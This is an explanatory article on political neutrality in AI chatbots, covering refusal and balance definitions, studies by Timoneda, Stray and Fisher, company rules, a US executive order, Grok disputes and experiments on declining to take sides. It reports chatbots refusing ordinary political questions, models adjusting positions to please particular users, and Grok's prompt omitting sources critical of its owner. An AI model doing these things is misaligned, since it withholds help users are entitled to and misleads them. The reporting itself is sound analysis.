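# When users see an AI's even-handed answers as taking a side

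## What counts as a neutral answer, and to whom

Many people now put political questions to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Several of the companies that build these systems aim for even-handedness, which means treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of argument. Some users still read the answers as partisan. An answer's perceived slant, the political side readers think it favours, depends on the reader as well as the wording.

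### Four answers to one question

Should a country keep the death penalty for murder? A chatbot might reply in any of these four ways (the wording is made up for illustration):

- Refusal: "I'm not able to discuss that topic. Can I help with something else?"
- Hedged answer: "This is a complex and deeply emotional issue. Views differ widely, the research is hard to interpret, and a lot depends on what you value."
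- Balanced answer: "Supporters argue that some murders are so grave that only death is a proportionate punishment, and that an executed murderer cannot kill again. Opponents argue that courts sometimes convict innocent people, that nobody can undo an execution, and that prison already protects the public."
- One-sided answer: "No. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and nobody can undo an execution. Prison protects the public well enough."

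In a refusal, the chatbot declines to address the question. A hedged answer stresses complexity or uncertainty without developing either side's case, while a balanced answer states each case at similar length and endorses neither. All three are non-committal because none takes a position. A model's default answer is the one it gives without instructions about political stance, and it can be any of these.

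A reader gets nothing from a refusal. She learns from a hedge that the question is hard, which she probably knew. A balanced answer gives her arguments that could change her mind. So an experiment on how people react to a refusal is weak evidence about how they would react to a balanced answer. Researchers use the same words for different kinds of answer, which makes this distinction hard to follow.

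The political scientist Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems and counted an answer as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it fully described both sides. Google's Gemma 4 typically answered the first question about abortion with a long account of both sides, and all 900 of its abortion answers counted as refusals. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a narrower rule, counting a refusal only when the model declined to help or to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 92 percent of its abortion answers by Timoneda's rule, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5 percent of requests across 150 political topics by Anthropic's. Neither number alone shows how often Claude refuses, because each depends on the definition used. The models and prompts also differ (Anthropic's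 set includes requests for essays, stories and analyses), so the definitions don't explain the whole gap.

A non-committal answer is also different from a moderate one. Someone who would keep the death penalty only for mass murder holds a moderate view, and committed people on both sides can reject it. The balanced answer above contains no such view. Studies that place answers on a scale often put refusals at the midpoint anyway, and Timoneda shows that this can hide differences between chatbots. On a scale from 0 to 10, a chatbot that refuses everyone, one that always endorses a compromise, and one that agrees with liberals and conservatives in turn could all average 5.

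### Neutral in the text and neutral to readers

One way to check the balanced answer is to inspect the text to see whether the two cases are similar in length, use comparable evidence and avoid loaded words. The other is to show it to supporters and opponents of the death penalty and ask whether it is fair.

Tests of the first sort, called content-based evaluations, usually rely on a grader model, which is an AI model that marks another model's answers. In Anthropic's test, the model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, and the grader compares its answers. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. Perception-based evaluations instead score answers by what human readers say about them.

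Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for relying on readers to judge whether an answer is neutral. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a target called maximum equal approval, which is the answer with the highest approval that opposing sides share equally. He draws on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, whose test is whether the parties to a dispute can agree that an article presents their views fairly. Stray considers objectivity insufficient because a writer can mislead with true statements alone, by omitting some facts and giving others undue weight. For example, an answer on the death penalty that listed only wrongful convictions might contain no falsehoods. He also rejects a ban on persuasion, because a model trained never to shift anyone's opinion would have to withhold good arguments, which ought to change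 minds.

An answer can have either kind of neutrality without the other. Arguments of equal length, for example, may not be equally strong. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 20 issues, including the death penalty. To produce balanced answers, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write a separate argument for each side, then compress the two into paragraphs of equal length, with a closing that took no side. They also varied which side came first. They point out that these steps did not guarantee equal approval, because one side might distrust AI more or think the model had chosen weak arguments for it. People with strong views also tend to see balanced coverage as biased against their side, which is known as the hostile media effect.

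Readers can also be content with a biased answer when the bias is visible only by comparing conversations with different users. Timoneda found that Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users, compared with 3 percent of its answers to everyone else.

Results also depend on which readers a researcher asks. Stray and colleagues compared participants' positions across issues and found that opinions on the death penalty line up poorly with the general divide between American liberals and conservatives. A survey that sorts readers by party may therefore mix supporters and opponents of the death penalty in both groups. The question matters too, because readers could see no slant in a refusal and still disapprove of it.

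### Three complaints

People who dislike a non-committal answer do not all dislike the same thing about it.

Some users suspect that the answer secretly favours the other side. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues objected that Claude's default answer on birthright citizenship called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". That objection is reasonable, and such suspicions are sometimes plainly right. Stray repeatedly asked a small Llama model, made by Meta, whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, until he had three contrasting answers. Two of them took opposite sides, even though both opened with a remark that the question was complex and a promise of objective analysis.

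Other readers complain of false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or the moral case strongly favors one. A participant who read a balanced answer on school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schooling, wrote that "There are not two sides of this coin". But Americans are divided over vouchers. The comment shows how certain one reader was, and not every complaint like it identifies real false balance.

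A third group objects that declining to judge protects the status quo. On this view, if a chatbot will not say whether executions are wrong, the executions go on. But the same answer would protect the opposite policy in a country without the death penalty. Stray and colleagues address a broader version of the objection, citing the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, that treating unequal parties equally reproduces the inequality. They reply that equal weighting gives a minority more influence than its numbers would, that openly favouring the weaker side would drive others to separate sources of information, and that people dispute which side is weaker. Equal weighting seems a real gain for small groups, but it does little for prisoners on death row, who would barely register in a survey of either side. The researchers acknowledge that equal approval may not always be the right measure.

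These complaints call for conflicting changes to an answer. Removing every hint of a verdict may reassure readers who suspect favouritism, but it will irritate readers who think the matter is settled and readers who want the law changed.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether executions deter murder is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer, while whether a murderer deserves to die is a question of value that no study could settle. Stray and colleagues chose only issues of value, so they would ask whether people favour carbon taxes but not whether the climate is changing.

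Some moral questions have settled answers, as some factual ones do, so a chatbot cannot always be neutral by stating the facts and balancing the values. Timoneda set a target in advance for each of the four political topics in the experiment. On abortion, a neutral answer had to fall between 4 and 6 on the ten-point scale. The target was 10 for climate change, because of the scientific evidence, and 10 for the condemnation of Nazism, which is a moral judgment. Five of the six systems kept their positions on these settled topics whatever the user believed, and xAI's Grok 4.3 moved furthest towards the views of climate sceptics. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, asking Claude to give several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus".

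Someone still has to decide which questions are settled. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions, and expected direct answers to them. Of two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 percent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time. Whether giving several viewpoints was commendable or created a false balance depends on whether one thinks human rights are up for debate, and the researchers describe their choice of desired answers as subjective. An opponent of the death penalty could cite the Declaration's right to life to argue that the death penalty is a settled question too.

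Even factual questions don't always have a clearly neutral answer. Stray thinks it would be tiresome for a chatbot to hedge about whether the earth is round. But in the later study, he and his colleagues suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. If so, a reader who distrusts the institutions behind a "settled" finding will see even a plain statement of it as partisan.

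### How developers make a model even-handed

Developers influence political answers during training and again when they put the model into a product. In the usual training sequence, as Timoneda describes it, a model first learns to predict the next fragment of text, which gives it broad knowledge but no particular way of responding. Developers then train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Next, the model generates several answers to the same prompt, typically between four and nine, and people rank them from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If raters consistently prefer a balanced answer on the death penalty to a one-sided one, the chatbot will shift toward balanced answers.

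The people who write the rating guidelines and the raters who apply them make the political judgments. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings teaches models sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which conflicts with treating all users alike.

Anthropic uses character training, in which it rewards a model for answers that come close to a set of written traits. One of the traits it has published is that Claude should answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". That goal concerns what readers will conclude, but the company's published test scores the text of the answers.

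The other tool is the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The section on even-handedness in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, instructs Claude to state settled facts and broad consensus plainly and to add "no verdict of its own on what is genuinely contested". It also permits Claude to decline a request for a one-word answer on a contested issue. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), training builds in the behaviour and the system prompt reinforces it in every conversation on Claude.ai.

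Anthropic found that system prompts can make a substantial difference, though they are not foolproof. Software developers who connect to Claude directly can write their own instructions and need not follow the company's standards on political balance. Anthropic's 2025 comparison ran Grok 4 and Llama 4 with their system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. A test result therefore applies only to the model and configuration tested, on that date, and may not describe what people see in the app. Developers can also add filters that block a question or alter an answer, and an outsider usually cannot tell whether the model, the system prompt or a filter produced the behaviour.

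### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. They argue on philosophical grounds that the ideal of neutrality itself endorses values such as tolerance and civility, that moderate views are political positions too, and that doing nothing implicitly favours whichever side is stronger. They add that nobody could verify that an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Their technical reasons are that people with opinions wrote the training data and ranked the answers, and that a model that is neutral on average can still produce a slanted answer because its output is partly random.

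"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" argues that full neutrality is out of reach. It takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and proposes eight ways to approximate it.

| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | The system gives no answer | Users lose useful information |
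| Single answer | Avoidance | The system gives related information only | Users may be confused, or take a bare fact as an endorsement |
| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | The system presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide what is reasonable; weak views gain standing |
| Single answer | Output transparency | The system labels the bias in its answer | The biased content can still do harm |
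| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | The system treats all users and similar topics alike | Less room for personal help; a slant can remain |
| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's leaning | Users hear their own views back |
| Whole system | System transparency | The developer documents the system's biases | Users who know of a bias can still be swayed |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings coexist | Contradictory answers; more room for misinformation |

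The point about moderate views is a stronger objection to a chatbot that recommends a compromise than to a balanced answer, which recommends nothing. A balanced answer is still open to some objection, because somebody had to choose the sides and the arguments. The claim about inaction is harder to assess, because it depends on how much a chatbot's silence affects anything. Fisher and colleagues also concede that a narrower neutrality may be possible, one that only forbids justifying political principles by claiming that some conception of the good life is superior. They show that no answer can be neutral in every sense at once, but it does not follow that all answers are equally biased.

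If they are right, a company that promises neutrality has to specify which approximation it means, because some of the eight contradict each other. In Timoneda's experiment, the abortion answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative users, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. That result is a failure by the standard of uniform neutrality but a partial success by the standard of reflective neutrality. A good score on one approximation also doesn't show that a user's complaint about another is wrong.

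Different questions may need different approximations of neutrality, and Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing among them. The tree is easy to apply to "Where can I vote?" but harder to apply to "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because people interpret its sorting questions differently.

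## Company and government rules on contested questions and public figures

Companies' rules for their models combine several of these approximations. Anthropic revises Claude's system prompt as it releases new models. Recent versions include Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, and the Claude Opus 5 prompt of 9 November. OpenAI's main document is the Model Spec, a long public description of how its models should behave, with sample answers labeled as compliant or as violations. The 27 October version (OpenAI, 2025) covers political questions in detail. That December, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes system prompts for its chatbot Grok. The best-known ones date from July 2025, so newer Grok models may run on different instructions.

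The three companies differ most on what a model should do when a user demands a verdict.

| Situation | Claude | ChatGPT | Grok (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensitive political topic | Discusses virtually any topic factually | Never avoids a topic solely because it is controversial | Makes "politically incorrect" claims if good evidence supports them |
| A question with several views | Presents them where there is no empirical or moral consensus | Presents them on most moral questions, with space in proportion to acceptance and evidence | Looks for a non-partisan view |
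| A risk of false balance | States settled facts and broad consensus plainly | Answers directly if there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view | Relies on empirical evidence over anecdote |
| A demand to pick a side | Adds no verdict on contested matters; may decline a one-word answer | May make an openly arbitrary choice | May ignore the demand |

### A goal about readers and rules about text

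One trait Anthropic describes for Claude sets a goal for how readers see it. Nobody should be able to tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal, and Claude should want to "come across as thoughtful and fair to everyone".

Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral terms rather than loaded ones where it can, to be accurate and comprehensive on any topic, and not to volunteer political opinions. If a user asks for the best case for a view, Claude should usually provide it. That case should pass what Anthropic calls the Ideological Turing Test, meaning that people who hold the view would recognize and support the description.

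Claude can meet the goal about readers while breaking the rules about text. A refusal such as "I'm not able to discuss that topic" shows no political leaning, so it meets the goal perfectly, and a vague hedge does nearly as well. Only the rules about text require Claude to write something useful. Claude can also follow those rules and miss the goal about readers, since some American readers will take an accurate answer about climate change as a sign of liberal politics. Anthropic lists its aims without ranking them, though the Opus 5 prompt's instruction to state settled facts plainly suggests that accuracy should take priority.

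Some of the traits are also hard to reconcile with the rules. One commits Claude to avoiding rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. But a well-written case for a view is persuasive, and a user can paste it into an advertisement. Presumably Anthropic means "unduly" to separate manipulation from honest argument, so Claude has to judge which is which. Another trait discourages Claude from pushing people to challenge their own perspectives. Claude can still give them the evidence without suggesting that they reconsider. This is more cautious than Stray's position on persuasion.

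Anthropic trains Claude to respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints when it discusses cultural change. This looks like a correction for a suspected lean to the left. A conservative who expected a lecture may find the answers fair, while a progressive who asked about same-sex marriage may wonder why Claude brought up tradition. Anthropic describes the process as experimental and regularly revises the traits it trains Claude to have.

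### How much space each side gets

Anthropic asks for equal depth, while OpenAI tells its models to present the strongest arguments for each position and to divide attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. OpenAI's sample answer on raising taxes on the wealthy gives each side about a paragraph, so the two standards lead to much the same answer there. But if four in five people agreed on a question, ChatGPT would give the minority view a shorter case, and a reader who held that view could cite the word count as proof of bias. Acceptance and evidence can also conflict, because a popular policy may have little evidence behind it, and OpenAI doesn't say which should take priority.

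OpenAI says that how neutral its model should be depends on the type of question. If someone asks whether the earth is flat, the model should follow the evidence. If someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But if someone asks whether genocide is justified or whether slavery should be legal, it should clearly say that both are wrong. OpenAI concedes that its approach will be controversial, because a model may stay neutral on things that some people find morally offensive.

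OpenAI calls false balance "false neutrality". In one of its examples, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The model should answer yes, and OpenAI marks "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives" as a violation. In another, the user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and demands a one-word answer. The compliant answer is "Yes", even though it may offend some readers. Almost nobody disputes these answers, so the examples give little guidance on questions that one large group considers settled and another doesn't. The model may explain directly that a theory has no factual support, but it shouldn't condemn the theory wholesale or try to talk the user out of it.

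In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day. The answer OpenAI labels compliant begins "Absolutely!" and talks about history, family and freedom. The answer it labels a violation also approves of celebrating, but adds that the day invites critical conversations about the nation's history and about marginalized communities. OpenAI objects that this implies there is a correct way to celebrate. So in OpenAI's view, adding a second perspective made the answer less neutral, because the user had asked for reassurance and got a political reading of the holiday.

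OpenAI was predicting a reader's reaction when it wrote that example and its example about getting a dog, where it faults an answer that favors adoption because the moralistic tone might alienate people considering a breeder. These predictions seem reasonable, but they are guesses about one kind of reader. Someone who finds Independence Day painful could just as easily read "Absolutely!" as taking a side.

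### When a model may decline

OpenAI says that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", a complaint some users also make. Its main example is a question about Tiananmen Square. OpenAI rejects both a plain refusal and a fluent answer that describes the square's monuments and parades but never mentions the 1989 massacre. The second answer is worse in one respect, because a reader who didn't know the history wouldn't realize anything was missing.

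The standard is looser when a user asks for the model's own opinion. OpenAI's rules allow at least two answers to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" The model can say that it has no opinions on the topic but can present varying perspectives, and then ask "Why do you ask?", without giving an argument for either side. It can also call the topic complex and give one sentence to each side's case. A user could reasonably find the first answer evasive, even though it follows the rules.

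The rule against avoiding topics also has less force than the rule about objectivity. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Objectivity is a "user-level" default, which only an explicit instruction can override. The rule that no topic is off limits is a "guideline", which the model may adjust to context without such an instruction. An airline's customer service bot could therefore presumably steer a passenger away from abortion even if the airline never mentioned politics. OpenAI cautions that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, which it tries to write zero to three months ahead of what they can do.

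Anthropic also counts refusal as a possible form of bias, arguing that a model that won't engage with some arguments fails to respect the user's independence. Yet the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, found frequent refusals in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's own test, Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3 percent of requests.

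The two results are compatible because the Brookings researchers asked each chatbot to choose its preferences from a list of answers, while Anthropic mostly asked for help with essays, arguments and analyses. A model that follows Anthropic's rules should help with an essay for either side but decline to give a preference. The researchers suspected that Anthropic had added safeguards that encourage refusals on political questions, but the existing rule against sharing personal opinions could produce the same pattern. When Sonnet 4.5 did choose an option, it sometimes wrote that the choice was arbitrary and that it had chosen only because the researchers insisted.

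OpenAI recommends a similar approach when a user says that the model has to pick a side or the user will be punished. Its sample answer flips an imaginary coin and lands on "YES". The model should also remind users that its choice doesn't necessarily reflect the developer's view. This gives the user an answer without presenting it as a conviction, but a reader who sees only a screenshot of the "YES" won't know that it came from an imaginary coin flip.

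### Rating politicians and parties

One quiz question in the Brookings study came close to asking for a judgment of politicians: it asked chatbots to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. The researchers opened a new conversation for each question and repeated it three times. If a chatbot refused, they pressed it up to five more times. Most chatbots answered the other questions after one or two nudges, but on this one nearly all of them either rated both parties at 50 or gave no rating. Google's Gemini consistently refused to answer questions in either quiz, saying that as an AI it has no political beliefs. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social media company Gab, rated Democrats at 20 and Republicans at 70.

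Giving both parties a 50 is a claim that they are equally good, though it may look like a refusal to rate them. Someone who thinks one party is a danger to the country will see it as false balance. Refusing to rate them avoids that claim but gives the user less.

OpenAI's rules on individual politicians are mainly about persuasion. ChatGPT can write a speech on why a candidate is the best choice, because the speech is for a general audience. It can't write a letter that exploits a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts designed to stir up one age group against a government. A harder case is a 41-year-old father who is thinking of voting for one candidate and asks ChatGPT to change his mind. OpenAI wants it to give him relevant information and general arguments for the opponent, but not to tailor them to him, because people could otherwise get around the ban by posing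 as the person they want to manipulate. Since the father asked to be challenged, he may take the more generic reply as reluctance to criticize his candidate.

In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures and persuasive content that attributes invented quotations to them. Claude can still discuss politicians factually, because the prompt lets it discuss virtually any topic objectively. The rule applies to every party, but a user who is refused a comic poem about a president sees only that refusal, and may assume that the other party's supporters had similar requests granted.

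Both companies apply their rules to themselves. OpenAI tells its models to write a critique of OpenAI if a user asks for one. Anthropic added a notice about export controls that affected its own models to the Opus 5 prompt, and the software developer Simon Willison published part of the notice. Although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the dispute, it told Claude to treat the controls like any other current political topic, with a fair and accurate account and no personal opinions.

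These rules don't settle how an AI should answer when a question about a politician mixes fact and judgment. If a user asks which politician has told the most lies and the record is lopsided, giving every politician equal space would mislead. But someone still has to decide what counts as a lie and which fact-checkers to trust.

### The US government as a customer

Political bias in generative AI first became a public controversy in early 2024. Google's Gemini had generated historically inaccurate images of Nazis, America's founders and nineteenth-century senators, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias in training. Conservatives accused the technology companies of having a "woke" agenda. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

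The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which covers historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, objectivity and openness about uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which requires models to be nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order doesn't regulate what a company offers the public, but a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public has a reason to meet the order's terms everywhere.

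The order also takes a position on which ideas are ideological. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, noted that its targets include diversity, equity and inclusion. Brookings adds that the order's definition of ideological bias includes "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Americans disagree about these subjects, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* observed that the definition favors the government's own position on them. A balanced answer on whether systemic racism exists would give a strong case that it does, and a supplier would have to guess whether an official would read that as neutral or as the bias the order forbids.

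Later guidance was less partisan in tone. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo issued on 11 December, set out how agencies should apply the order. Its author, Russell Vought, directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing. The memo uses the word "woke" only in the title of the order. *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (Axios, 2025) compared the memo to the way a government would handle high-risk contracts.

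Most of the memo concerns paperwork. Every supplier of a language model has to provide four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can also ask about system prompts, content filters, training outside the United States and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. It can also request the results of bias tests, and Vought gives the example of paired prompts on political topics. Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply its principles to them too. It expires after two years unless the director extends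 it.

The requirements took effect in contracts during 2026. Agencies had until 11 March to update their purchasing policies. On 8 May the Department of Energy issued a contract clause in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Contractors must test for ideological bias, including with paired prompts where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. If the government finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra cost. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The clause doesn't yet cover the contractors that manage and operate the department's own sites.

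The clause is stricter than the order in one respect. The order forbids developers from *intentionally* building in partisan judgments. The clause requires contractors to ensure that default answers do not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", so a contractor could breach it without intending any slant. Taken literally, the clause also covers mistaken viewpoints. An accurate answer about whether vaccines cause autism disadvantages the view that they do, even though the same clause requires accuracy. The department probably won't punish a contractor for that answer, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

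Both documents rely on tests of text, and neither requires suppliers to ask readers with different politics whether answers seem fair. Users' perceptions do enter the process when they report an answer they consider biased, but the government decides whether the complaint is justified. In a March article in *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

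Political pressure on the companies went beyond the contracts. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic published its bias test in November 2025, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was complaining of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company. But Roytburg (2025) noted in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* that the training dated back to early 2024, before the order. Except in Grok's case, the Brookings researchers found no evidence that mainstream chatbots had become meaningfully more conservative to suit the new administration.

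### Disputes over Grok

In February 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, noticed that Grok would not name Musk when they asked who spread misinformation. Its system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change and blamed a former OpenAI employee at xAI who had edited the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

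The bias in Grok's answers lay in which sources it left out, so the answers need not have contained any false statements or loaded words. Readers who didn't already know about those sources wouldn't have noticed they were missing. Users could prove their suspicion only because Grok's maker, xAI, had let people inspect the prompt. The instruction to leave out the sources protected xAI's owner, and it would also have broken OpenAI's rule against steering users by concealing relevant facts.

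In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The version he released the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Neither answer is neutral, because people with different politics rank these dangers differently. A balanced answer would have described several possible threats and explained who worries about each.

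xAI changed Grok's general instructions around the same time. The new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Fortune (2025) quoted Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who explained that a new system prompt can change a chatbot's behavior quickly, without a full update of the model. xAI presented the change as a correction for bias. But an instruction to distrust the media takes a position on which sources to believe before the user has asked anything.

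The updates changed Grok's answers unevenly. *The New York Times* put the same political questions to successive versions. By 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The Brookings researchers also got mixed results from their two quizzes. One showed a clear shift to the right, while the other classified Grok as an "establishment liberal". So a short instruction can shift a model's politics without controlling them, and a company that wrote a perfectly neutral prompt could expect similarly uneven results.

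Grok began posting antisemitic remarks soon after the July changes, and PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, traced such failures to the chatbot's training material and instructions. xAI blamed a line telling Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison looked for that line in xAI's published prompt history and didn't find it, which means the public record of Grok's instructions was incomplete at the time.

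Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete as well. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations and got a description of rules that are not in the published text. According to Claude, more instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. Nothing suggests that these instructions concern politics, but outsiders can't check.

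OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also tells its models to keep the exact wording of system messages private by default, so users largely have to trust that it keeps the promise. Companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In OpenAI's example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks for its opinion gets a firm "No", and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the developer changed the default.

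## Psychology experiments on people who decline to take sides

People often suspect that someone who stays silent on an issue is hiding an opinion, and some users suspect the same of chatbots. Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires*, tested for this suspicion in eleven experiments with 4,383 participants, mostly recruited online. All the speakers in these experiments were people, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy.

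### From silence to hidden opposition

Suppose a new employee joins an office where almost everyone wants stricter gun laws. Over lunch somebody asks what she thinks, and she says she doesn't want to express an opinion. In Silver and Shaw's account, a coworker reasons roughly that the new employee knows what everyone else thinks, so if she agreed, she could have truthfully said so with nothing to lose. The coworker concludes that she probably disagrees and is trying to hide it, and so trusts her less than someone who simply says "I disagree".

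If that account is right, people should infer opposite beliefs from the same words when the audience's views are reversed. In Experiment 1a, 301 participants each read about one of three public figures: a county judge asked whether abortion should be legal, a businessman asked whether football players may kneel during the national anthem, or an elected representative asked whether Confederate statues should come down. All three replied that the issue was very complex and they couldn't take a side at this time. The researchers varied only whether the audience mostly held the liberal or the conservative view.

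Participants then guessed what the speaker really believed, on a scale from -3 (strongly liberal) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (strongly conservative). Their guesses averaged +1.11 when the audience was liberal and -0.89 when it was conservative. The pattern held for each of the three issues. Participants inferred that the speaker mildly disagreed with the audience, about a third of the way from neutral to the end of the scale, even though the reply contained no political content.

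A second version with 430 participants used more ordinary speakers: an English professor at a department meeting and a cousin at a family barbecue. The averages were +0.99 and -1.22. Across the experiments, participants' own politics made no consistent difference to these guesses. The inference therefore differs from the hostile media effect, which depends on the observer's own views.

### Silence compared with open disagreement

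The effects were weaker when participants watched real people. In one experiment, 187 participants watched a short press clip in which the owner of the Kansas City Chiefs, an American football team, avoided a question about kneeling. They guessed +0.24 if they believed the audience was liberal and -0.04 if they believed it was conservative. This difference was just short of statistical significance. In another experiment, 300 participants watched a singer from the Backstreet Boys tell a reporter that he was neutral and found the question uncomfortable. They guessed +0.38 if they believed the audience was liberal and -0.34 if they believed it was conservative.

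Silver and Shaw also asked viewers to imagine that the man had instead openly taken the side they opposed. Viewers who shared the supposed audience's opinion predicted that they would trust him slightly more in that case, by 0.33 points for the owner and 0.20 for the singer on a scale from -3 to +3. The result for the singer was only marginally significant, and people don't always predict their own reactions well.

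Experiment 3 avoided that problem by showing different participants different replies. A businessman considering a run for office either declined to take a side on kneeling or contradicted his audience. The 401 participants rated their trust in him on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.48 when he declined and 5.39 when he contradicted the audience. Even participants who shared the audience's view trusted him more when he disagreed with them (5.01 against 3.25), but they were not significantly more willing to vote for him (3.33 against 2.91).

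Two further experiments put money at stake. In the first, 600 Americans told an anonymous partner whether they thought ordinary citizens should be allowed to own guns. The partner agreed, disagreed or declined to take a side. The two then played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other.

| Partner's response | Trust (1 to 7) | Participants who cooperated |
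|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 5.27 | 90.1% |
| Disagreed | 5.07 | 72.7% |
| Declined to take a side | 4.20 | 70.5% |

Participants trusted partners less for staying silent, but cooperated with them about as often as with partners who disagreed with them. In the second game, participants had to choose between the two. Of 402 participants, 61.2 percent preferred to play with a partner who had disagreed with them about guns, and 38.8 percent with one who had declined to give a view. The researchers never asked these participants to guess anyone's beliefs, so the distrust arises even without a survey question to prompt it.

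### When people forgive it

An experiment with 525 participants provides the best evidence that people don't simply dislike the middle ground. Participants read about a businesswoman running for office who told a rally that she couldn't take a side on border security spending. They rated her 3.04 for trust, compared with 5.21 when she openly opposed the crowd. A third group read the same public reply but also learned that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral in that debate. Trust rose to 5.02, and the inference that she secretly opposed the crowd almost disappeared. She also got more voting support than in either other version.

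Another experiment varied whether the speaker had a motive to hide his views. The 499 participants read about a county judge who told an interviewer that he wasn't sure what he thought about gun control and added, "Consider me neutral." Some read that he was two weeks from an election, others that he was two weeks from retirement. To those who read that he was retiring, he didn't seem to be hiding an opposing view, and they trusted him more than the election group did (3.86 against 3.19).

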